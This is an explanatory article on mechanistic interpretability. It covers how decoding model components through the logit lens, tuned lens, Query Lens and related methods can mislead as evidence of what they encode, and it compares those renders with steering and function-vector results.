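# Decoding a model's internal components into text or images as evidence of what they encode

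## What it means to render a component, and what a render could prove

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Those numbers mean little to a person reading them, so researchers often isolate one part of a network and convert it into words or a picture. For example, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) claim in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a small part of the image generator Stable Diffusion encodes Van Gogh's style. They support this claim with images generated from that part alone, which show stylistic patterns without a scene.

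A render is an image or word list that a decoder produces from an isolated part of a network, called the component. The decoder can be the network's own final layer, a second language model, or an image generator. Renders are persuasive because anyone can look at them. How much a render proves depends on what the rest of the network does with the component, which the render usually doesn't show.

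### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the vector, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

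h_ℓ = h_0 + (all attention updates up to layer ℓ) + (all MLP updates up to layer ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's vector before any layer has acted on it. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one position while processing an input.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks supply the updates. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to each position it can attend to, combines the vectors there using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. Researchers say these modules "read from" and "write to" the stream, meaning only that a module's output depends on part of the stream and that the module adds something to it. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token. Tokens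 with higher scores are more likely to come next.

Single numbers in these vectors rarely have a clear meaning. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a line through the space of activations, and the dot product φ·h gives the strength of direction φ in activation h. Several directions together span a subspace. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few parts in a large set. Each part has its own direction, called an SAE feature. Researchers can render any of these components.

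To find out what a component does, researchers change it and watch the output, in one of these ways:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and measures what changes in the output. An unchanged output doesn't show that the component is idle, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may have a redundant copy or another route to the same result.
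- Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and checks which way the output moves. If adding a supposed "anger" direction makes the text angrier, the direction is at least enough to push the model that way.
- Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of moving activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and watching the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".

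### The argument from a render

To use a render as evidence, a researcher isolates a component, passes it through a decoder, recognises some concept C in the result, and concludes that the component encodes C.

Neuroscientists have long argued this way about brains. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the inference the decoder's dictum: if researchers can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. They argue that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information their decoder uses. For example, classifiers decode the direction of a moving stimulus more reliably from scans of V1, the primary visual cortex, than from scans of area V5/MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode motion direction and fewer than half of V1's neurons are sensitive to motion at all. The explanation seems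 to be a response bias that is present in V1 but not in MT+, and that has little to do with how either region codes for motion.

Some of these problems don't apply to artificial networks. Each data point in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, whereas an interpretability researcher can read every number in the model exactly, change any of them, and run the model again. If the decoder is the unembedding, the researcher also knows exactly what the decoder computes. But what a decoder can extract may still differ from what the rest of the network extracts. Barez and colleagues hold that tokens decoded from an intermediate activation show at most what can be recovered from it, which may not be what the model uses.

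Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. In those terms, a render is a description, which gives a hypothesis about the component. They complain that the field has commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

### Four things that "encodes" can mean

Much of the slack in the argument is in the word "encodes". It can stand for any of four claims, which ask for progressively more evidence:

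1. Decodability: C can be decoded from the component.
2. Covariation: the component varies with C on natural inputs.
3. Use: later layers use the component for C.
4. Naming: C is the right and complete name for the component.

For decodability the render is itself the evidence, provided that a random component doesn't yield something equally suggestive.

Covariation takes data. A researcher can render a direction from a model's weights without running the model on a single input, and such a render can't show when the direction is active. To find that out, one has to run many ordinary inputs, some with C and some without, and measure the component on each. The philosopher Cameron Yetman gives the condition an exact form. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks for mutual information between an internal state R and a feature z:

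I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

H is entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable, so the formula gives how much knowing z reduces the surprise in R. Any value above zero meets the condition, which makes it easy to meet. In Yetman's own example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it.

To show that a model uses a component to represent C, a researcher has to intervene on the component and get a change that fits C. Yetman observes that a person who can only use a map to soak up spilled milk isn't using what the map shows. Similarly, an ablation that turns a model's text into gibberish proves that the component matters, but it is not evidence that the component matters as a representation of C. The researcher needs to predict a particular change, find it, and check that unrelated behaviour stays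 intact. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison.

There is some disagreement over whether representation also requires the possibility of error. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a component represents a property: the component must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the component to misrepresent the property. Yetman drops the third. A map with correct highways and mistakes everywhere else will serve a driver who never leaves the highway, so success does not always require overall accuracy. That seems right as philosophy, but Harding's third criterion still suggests a useful experiment. One could find an input on which the component is active although C is absent, and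 see whether the model behaves as if C were present.

The naming claim is the hardest to establish. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals). The evidence only rules out some explanations and can't distinguish between those that remain. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the test inputs, no measurement on those inputs can settle which of the two the component tracks.

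Joshi and colleagues conclude that neither descriptions that predict a component's activity nor interventions can fix its meaning precisely. For practical purposes, it may be enough to test C against rival names on inputs where they predict different effects, and to keep the name that predicts correctly. Even then, the name applies only to this component. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

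### What a component reads and what it writes

A component has an input side and an output side, and they need not have the same meaning. Attention heads make the difference easy to state. Once a head has settled how much weight to give each position, one matrix W determines what it does with the content it finds there. Singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, splits that matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

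W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures the strength of the incoming vector along u, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result to the stream along v, so u is the reading direction and v is the matching writing direction. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) apply this to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. In the version they mainly study, each head yields 64 such pairs.

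A head might read "France" and write "Paris". A researcher would call it a country head after rendering the reading direction, or a capital-city head after rendering the writing direction, and both renders would be accurate. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish what makes a component active from what happens after it is active, and they prefer descriptions that cover both. In an SAE, likewise, one set of weights determines when a feature is active and another determines what it adds to the reconstructed activation.

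Gentile and colleagues turn singular vectors into short word lists. One vector's list includes "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They point out that a writing direction's actual contribution also depends on the attention weights and on how well the input matches its reading direction. Even a good word list for a writing direction therefore describes only what the head would add, not which images, if any, would make the head add it.

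### A toy model with two misleading components

A model with three numbers in its residual stream is enough to show how a render and an effect can part ways. Call the state h = (h1, h2, h3). The output layer reads coordinate 1 as the score for "cat" and coordinate 2 as the score for "dog", and it ignores coordinate 3. Before the output layer there is one later layer, which adds (−h1, 3·h3, 0) to the state. The state that reaches the output is then:

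(h1 − h1, h2 + 3·h3, h3) = (0, h2 + 3·h3, h3)

The later layer erases coordinate 1 and converts coordinate 3 into "dog" at triple strength. In one of its pairs of reading and writing directions, the reading direction is (0,0,1), which decodes to nothing, and the writing direction is (0,1,0), which decodes to "dog".

Now put two components in front of that layer. Component A writes (2,0,0) and component B writes (0,0,1). A researcher who decodes them with the output layer skips the later layer, and gets the scores in the middle column:

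| Component | Writes | Decoded score | Real change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | cat 2, dog 0 | cat 0, dog 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | cat 0, dog 0 | cat 0, dog +3 |

Component A reads as "cat" with a score of 2, but the later layer cancels all of it, so neither ablating A nor adding more of it changes the output. This is a false positive because the render shows a concept that A does not supply to the computation. Component B reads as nothing even though it raises "dog" by 3, which makes its render a false negative. Sharkey and colleagues explain the general fault, which is that applying the unembedding to a vector measures its direct effect on the output but omits its indirect effect through later layers. A has a direct effect of +2 on "cat" and an indirect effect of −2, while B's effect is entirely indirect.

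The example also shows that the stronger of the four claims don't always imply the weaker ones. The model uses B for "dog", although this decoder can't decode "dog" from B. A decoder that took the later layer into account would find it, so decodability always depends on the decoder.

A real model contains a component similar to Component A. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a small language model with four layers and found a first-layer attention head whose output later heads erase. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction, and together they remove about 90.7% of what the first-layer head wrote (the median over 300 text samples). When the researchers hid the head's output from those six, 91% of it was still in the stream after that layer's attention step, compared with 12% in a normal run.

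When decoded through the unembedding, the same head appears to promote certain words, including "bottom". The model does predict "bottom" on a prompt about something in a cupboard "either on the top or on the", and the decoded scores attribute part of that prediction to the head. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with activations from unrelated text 300 times, and the head's decoded score stayed the same. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high decoded scores, as expected of heads that respond to the prompt.

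This result comes from one head in one small model, and it only loosely matches the toy example. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the head's apparent contribution to the scores, whereas the toy layer cancels all of it. The patching test also tracked the head's decoded score rather than the model's actual prediction. The result is still good evidence that a trained model can contain a component whose render fits the prompt for reasons unrelated to it.

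### Where a render can go wrong

A render can fail at the isolation, at the decoder, or in the choice of what to show.

Isolation goes wrong when the researcher cuts out the wrong piece. Suppose someone treats A and B as a single component that writes (2,0,1). It decodes to "cat" with a score of 2, and removing it lowers "dog" by 3. The ablation would confirm that the component matters, but the render would be "cat", which comes from the half that does nothing.

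The decoder goes wrong when it treats the component differently from how the rest of the model does, as the output layer does with A and B. It can also lack the right vocabulary. Gentile and colleagues describe a direction that stands for "a red apple". If the list of available concepts has only "red" and "apple", a search for the nearest match may return either one and lose the combination.

The last step is choosing which renders to show, and that choice can mislead even when every render is accurate. A researcher who decodes a hundred components and publishes the five clearest will tend to publish components like A and leave out those like B, which decode to nothing.

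## Reading intermediate layers as words with the logit lens

The researcher in the toy example decoded each component with the model's own output layer. On a real language model, this technique is called the logit lens, after the logits, which are the raw scores that the unembedding assigns to tokens. The method comes from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. It needs no training and no second model, so anyone who can run a model and read its activations can use it.

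### From a vector to a ranking of words

In a normal run, a language model does three things to the vector that leaves its last layer. Layer normalisation centres the vector and rescales it to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W_U gives the token scores, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The logit lens does the same to the vector h_ℓ from an earlier layer ℓ:

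LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and position. Researchers usually print the top token of each ranking in a grid, with the layers along one side and the input text along the other.

Nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Slightly later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the ranking then moved fairly smoothly towards the model's final ranking. For example, after "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they gave "oreceptor" before the final "oregressive". The model's final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking by the middle layers.

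The post treats these grids as a series of improving guesses, but says the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it", because the activations probably hold other information that scores over tokens can't reveal.

In one of the post's examples, the input repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" the second time. The word ranks low at that position until the very last layers, so the model must have kept a record of it elsewhere. Nostalgebraist found that the word kept a very good rank at the position of the first "plasma". Input tokens often stayed at ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000 but doesn't show up in a grid that prints only the top token.

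### Why the lens works on some models and fails on others

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final vector equals h_ℓ plus all the later updates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero. Dropping them does little harm if they mostly refine what is already in h_ℓ.

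Nostalgebraist gives two reasons to expect intermediate layers to be readable through the logit lens. Because each layer adds to its input, it can easily learn to leave the vector mostly unchanged. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees that the lens will work. The post describes a hypothetical network that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vector. The rotations lose no information, yet the lens would print nonsense. A nonsensical readout is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

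GPT-2 turned out to be a favourable case. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model of similar design, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from a sample text before layer 21. On two others, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They trace the failures to differences between the vectors in the middle of a network and the vectors that the unembedding normally receives:

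- Offset: later updates don't average out to zero, and the model may rely on their average as a constant. The lens leaves that constant out.
- Scale: a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, and they differ from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, one of a family of open research models, layer 4 introduces two coordinates that dominate the others.
- Basis: even without those coordinates, the way the coordinates vary together drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer. A direction that stands for "dog" at layer 10 need not be the one that the unembedding converts into "dog".

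These mismatches bias the logit lens. Averaged over a large body of text, it gives some tokens far more probability than the model does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the discrepancy is about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M differ by only 0.0068 bits from those of Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger. A token can therefore appear in a grid because the lens inflates its probability on all inputs, and only a comparison with other inputs will reveal this.

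### The tuned lens

The remedy that Belrose and colleagues propose is to correct each vector before decoding it. For every layer they fit a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ supplies the missing offset, and A_ℓ corrects the scale and the basis. To fit them, the researchers keep the model's weights fixed, run ordinary text through it, and adjust A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so learning facts that the model lacks would not improve the fit. Fitting a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

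In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every layer. It also produced readable predictions from GPT-Neo at layers where the logit lens failed.

The tuned lens is still in regular use. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) relies on it because the direct readout can be unreliable in intermediate layers. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found that the direct readout fails in the middle of the network even in a model trained to have readable units, while the tuned lens shows the computation behind a completion several layers earlier.

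The size of A_ℓ was the main obstacle on large models, since its number of entries is the square of the vector's length. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) replace A_ℓ with a much smaller correction and fit 482 lenses to Llama-3.3-70B, including lenses for the outputs of attention and MLP blocks.

### Whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions

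A fitted decoder could pick up some pattern in the activations that predicts the output but that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this as follows:

1. They searched for the direction whose removal most changes the tuned lens's output at a given layer. To remove a direction, they set the activation's strength along it to its average over the dataset, because a zero might be a value that the model never normally encounters.
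2. They searched for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and repeated this to get a ranked set.
3. They removed each direction from the model's own activations, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model, which is good evidence against the worry that the lens relies on directions the model doesn't use. The match was looser for directions that barely affected the lens, since even these changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

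These numbers compare only the size of effects, and a direction could have a large effect on both the lens and the model while promoting different words in each. So the researchers ran a second test on Pythia 160M, in which they replaced the content of the lens's ten most influential directions with content from a different input. They then compared which tokens gained and lost probability in the lens and in the model. The changes agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

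Both results are averages over many inputs, so they justify some trust in the tuned lens as a whole but can't show that the word in a particular grid cell is right.

### Decoding an answer the model hasn't computed yet

The tuned lens may also show an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose that layer 10 of a model holds "France" and that layer 15 converts it to "Paris". The lens for layer 10 matches the final output best if it prints "Paris", so training will push it to do so. Someone reading the grid would then conclude that the model found the capital five layers earlier than it did. Pettyjohn and colleagues report this objection, that tuned lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate representations, from the developers of the Jacobian lens, a newer decoder based on how small changes at a layer affect the output.

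The causal experiment can't rule out the objection. In the example, removing "France" at layer 10 lowers the score for "Paris" in both the lens and the final output, even though layer 10 doesn't yet encode "Paris".

Skipping ahead to the final output helps when a researcher wants to predict a component's effect. In the toy model, a tuned lens would correctly give "dog" for component B. But skipping ahead can hide what a layer currently holds. For example, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) tests whether Llama-2 passes through English when it translates a French word into Chinese. The study applies the plain logit lens to 353 translation prompts and tracks the probabilities of the correct Chinese token and its English counterpart at each layer. The plain lens is cruder, but it suits this question better because a lens fitted to the final Chinese output could easily hide an English stage.

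The top token from a fitted lens can also depend on the choice of lens as well as the contents of the layer. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues compared a standard tuned lens with their own version, which arranges the same number of parameters differently. The two matched the model's output about equally well by the usual measure, KL divergence (0.543 for the standard lens and 0.539 for theirs, averaged over layers), but they gave the same top token only 79% of the time.

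### Word lists for single components

So far the lens has decoded the whole stream. Researchers also apply it to single parts, and for a fixed part they don't even have to run the model. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, start from the fact that an MLP block's update is a weighted sum:

update = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

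Each neuron has a fixed vector vᵢ, and mᵢ is how active the neuron is on the current input. Multiplying vᵢ by the unembedding gives a list of the tokens it would promote. One vector in GPT-2 gives "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

To see how typical such lists are, the researchers sampled ten vectors per layer from two models, a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing noted any pattern shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. They did the same for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, 37% of the real vectors' top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% did, compared with 22.7% for random vectors.

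Annotators found patterns in the tokens from random vectors about two-fifths as often as in those from real vectors. The real vectors clearly contain something that the random ones lack, but a single suggestive list of tokens is weak evidence. The gap was wider for patterns of meaning than for grammatical ones. In GPT-2, annotators assigned 24.9% of the real vectors' tokens to a concept such as "mammals", compared with 4% of the random vectors' tokens.

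Geva and colleagues also increased the weight of ten vectors, which cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. This supports the claim that the model uses these vectors roughly as their word lists suggest, though only for these ten, which were chosen for the purpose.

Belrose and colleagues later repeated the comparison with an automatic score, the average similarity between the tokens in a list. In Pythia 125M they decoded the right singular vectors of the attention heads' matrices (the v in the decomposition σuvᵀ above) and compared them with those of random matrices:

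| Decoder | Real matrices | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.116 | 0.070 |
| Tuned lens | 0.167 | 0.116 |

Random matrices decoded with the tuned lens scored as well as real matrices decoded with the logit lens. The tuned lens makes any list look more coherent, even one derived from noise, so a random control has to go through the same decoder as the real component. Most real singular vectors scored no better than random ones, but a very coherent minority raised the average. Both lenses did poorly in preliminary tests on larger models.

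These results are old and come from small models, but researchers still use the method. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, lists attention heads, neurons and SAE features among the components they decode this way. The survey warns that the method relies on the component and the output vocabulary sharing a space, an assumption that may be less accurate inside attention and MLP blocks than in the residual stream.

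### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to a component's output on a particular input. If we ignore the final normalisation, a token's final score is a sum with one term for each component that wrote to the residual stream. Decoding a component's output through the unembedding gives its term. A researcher might find, for example, that one attention head added 2 to the score for "Paris" and another subtracted 0.5.

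The sum is correct, but the terms are easy to misread. Janiak and colleagues explain that the method relies on an implicit assumption that whatever a component writes stays in the stream until the end. The first-layer head described earlier violates this assumption because later heads mostly erase its output. It gets a large term in the sum and the erasing heads get an opposite one (the two have a correlation of −0.70 over 30 text samples), so a researcher has to look at both terms to notice the cancellation.

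Janiak and colleagues chose the misleading examples deliberately. They first looked for tokens that the head's output happens to resemble when decoded, and found "State", "Church" and a double underscore as well as "bottom". Then they wrote prompts on which the model predicts those tokens for other reasons. After "I went to university at Michigan", for example, the model's logit for "State" is 1.89 higher than its logit for "University". Because the prompts were chosen this way, the experiment doesn't measure how common such errors are. The researchers recommend activation patching and averaging over prompts with different correct answers. Averaging would expose the error here because this head promotes much the same tokens on every input.

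*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) combines the logit lens with activation patching in a browser tool for people without a technical background. In one example, the logit lens at layer 20 on the word "Tower", from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that activation into a prompt that begins "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". A researcher who named the activation after its top token would have called it "France". But the second prompt has to be completed with a city, and one that had to be completed with a country might well have produced "France". The researcher would need to patch the activation into several prompts before deciding on a name.

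### Adding the effects that pass through later layers

If the trouble is that the logit lens skips the later layers, one can try to put them back. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, do this for SAE features. For each later module they compute a Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in the module's output for a small change in its input. A vector v that enters the stream before a module becomes v + Jv after it, or (I + J)v, where I is the identity matrix. Applying this for every module in turn and then decoding gives the score:

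score = W_U · (I + J_last) · … · (I + J_next) · v

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route from v to the output. The term that takes the identity from every bracket is W_U · v, which is the logit lens, and the other terms are the indirect effects.

In the toy model, this decoder avoids both the false positive and the false negative. The only later layer adds (−h1, 3·h3, 0). Its Jacobian takes component A's (2,0,0) to (−2,0,0), and the two vectors sum to zero, so "cat" disappears. It takes component B's (0,0,1) to (0,3,0), so "dog" appears with a score of 3.

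To test the method on real models, Lee and colleagues amplified each feature while the model continued neutral openings such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking and counted how many were also among the 25 that the lens had listed. GPT-5-nano, a language model, also rated each list from 0 to 10 on how well it centred on a single theme.

| Model | Promoted tokens found, logit lens | Promoted tokens found, Query Lens | Coherence, logit lens | Coherence, Query Lens |
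|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% | 5.1 | 7.0 |

Query Lens did better throughout, though the 95% confidence intervals on the promoted tokens overlap for the last two models. The gain is largest for features in early layers, which have more modules after them. For one GPT-2 feature, the logit lens lists fragments such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while Query Lens lists "forestry", "deforestation", "WWF" and "tree".

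Even the best average, 15.2%, is only about four tokens out of 25. The test is strict, since the exact token has to match, and random guessing would find almost none. Still, coherence is clearly a poor guide to accuracy. On Qwen-3-1.7B, the Query Lens lists had the highest coherence of all, 7.0, but contained fewer than one in ten of the tokens that the feature actually promoted.

The tuned lens did slightly worse here than the logit lens on all four models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the tuned lens is trained on whole activations, which combine many features, so it doesn't work reliably on a single feature's direction.

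They also built an input-side version, which works backwards from the weights that determine when a feature is active to the input tokens. On GPT-2 Small, its lists contained 39.3% of the tokens on which the features were most active in real text, compared with 7.8% for the corresponding logit lens. The same lists contained only 2.0% of the tokens that the features promoted. In practice, the tokens that activate a component are evidently very different from those it promotes.

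Query Lens relies on a Jacobian, which describes small changes around one particular input. A researcher who turns a feature up strongly may push the later modules well outside the range where that description is accurate.

### Steering with the lenses

The best evidence for the lenses comes from using them to change what models write. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens with SAEs, steering vectors and probes (small classifiers trained to detect a concept in activations). They tested the methods on GPT-2 Small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b.

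The experiment used ten simple topics, including "chess", "coffee", "yoga" and "San Francisco", and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". Steering with a lens meant decoding an activation into token scores, raising the chosen word's score until it dominated, and converting the scores back into an activation with an approximate inverse of the unembedding. An intervention succeeded if the word then appeared in the text. A language model rated the text for coherence, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings.

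For edits of the same size, the two lenses generally had the highest success rates. The one exception was a set of directions trained with labels, which was available only for Gemma2-2b. At edit sizes that kept the text nearly as coherent as unedited text, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs needed much larger edits, which the researchers attribute mostly to inaccurate labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" might actually respond to beans. The probes had detected every topic with 100% accuracy but steered worse than the lenses, which shows that decodable information can still give poor control over the output.

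This is causal evidence that the directions the lenses assign to simple words are enough to make models write those words. The setting favours the lenses, because every topic was a word or short phrase, success meant that the phrase appeared, and a lens edit pushes the activation directly towards the phrase's tokens. The result doesn't show that a model normally uses these directions to represent the topics. The SAE edits pointed almost at right angles to the lens edits, even when both worked, so more than one direction can make a model write about yoga. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave more coherent text than any of the interventions.

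In more recent work, Pettyjohn and colleagues applied lenses to every type of component and found that the places where a lens shows a behaviour most clearly are not necessarily where an intervention changes it most.

The lenses also depend on the concept having a word. Oskin found that most units in the model trained for readability respond selectively to something, but only about half write something that decodes to a category of words. The ones that don't decode tend to carry abstract concepts. Bhalla and colleagues met the same limit when they moved on to harder topics. They could steer for religion and gender by choosing ten relevant tokens for each, such as "holy" or "herself", but they couldn't run the logit lens for the concept of writing in French.

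## Function vectors that steer a model but decode to nonsense

A language model can represent a task such as English-to-French translation as a single vector, called a function vector, even though no token stands for writing in French. Adding the vector to the residual stream makes the model do the task on a prompt that doesn't ask for it. This is easy to score, so function vectors are useful for comparing a component's effect with the words it decodes to.

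### How to make a function vector

Language models can pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. After "France → Paris, Italy → Rome, Japan →", a model will usually write "Tokyo". The simplest recipe for a function vector takes the activations at one layer and at the last token, and subtracts:

FV = (mean activation with examples) − (mean activation without examples)

To steer the model, the researcher multiplies the function vector (FV) by a strength α and adds it to the activation h at the last token of a new prompt, which gives h + α·FV.

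Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors more selectively:

1. They ran the model on many prompts with examples of a task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts that paired each example with a random answer, so that the examples no longer defined a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.
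3. They repeated this for every head, kept the heads with the largest average effect over all tasks, and summed those heads' mean outputs for the task in question. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten heads.

Without examples, GPT-J got 5.5% of answers right, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector about a third of the way through the network raised this to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only questions that the models answer correctly when given ten examples.

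When the vectors were decoded with the unembedding, the country-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and the plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets". The antonym vector gave words about reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The English-French vector gave nonsense, although it steered the model about as well as the antonym vector did.

To find out whether these words account for the effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same top 100 tokens with the same probabilities, and steered with those. They also built vectors to match the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens. The accuracies without examples were:

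| Task | Original vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country-capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English-French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present-past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular-plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For most tasks, matching the scores of the top 100 tokens is not enough to restore the vector's effect. But in the English-French row, matching every token's score restores almost all of it, so the unembedding doesn't destroy the information. The information is spread over thousands of small differences between token scores that no one would read in a list.

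### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used the simpler subtraction recipe on 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, object colours and first letters. The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". Nadaf made a vector from each template and tested it on that template and the other seven. Testing on the other templates gave 56 directed pairs per task for each model, or 4,032 across all tasks and models. The wording of the template made little difference to accuracy. On the base version of Llama, the capital vectors had a mean accuracy of 0.665 on their own template and 0.632 on the others.

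Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens shows the answer but steering fails. Steering counts as a success if mean accuracy over the templates exceeds 0.10. The lens succeeds if, at its best layer, the answer's first token is among the top ten in more than 10% of cases. The 72 combinations of task and model came out the other way:

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
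| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

In the most dramatic case, the capitals task on base Llama, steering at layer 4 reaches an accuracy of 0.880, while neither the logit lens nor a simplified tuned lens ever exceeds 0.056. In Nadaf's layer-by-layer examples, vectors steer best at layers 2 to 8, but answers become readable only at layers 28 to 32. Across all combinations where both layers can be located, the median gap between them is 12 layers.

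### What the comparison measures

Nadaf ran the lens on activations from bare prompts, before adding the vector. On those prompts base Llama names the right capital only 8% of the time, so a lens score of 0.056 is about what one would expect. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy is 84%. The function vector adds information from such examples, which a lens on the bare prompt cannot detect. The table therefore compares two different states of the model, and a gap between them is weak evidence of how well the lens works.

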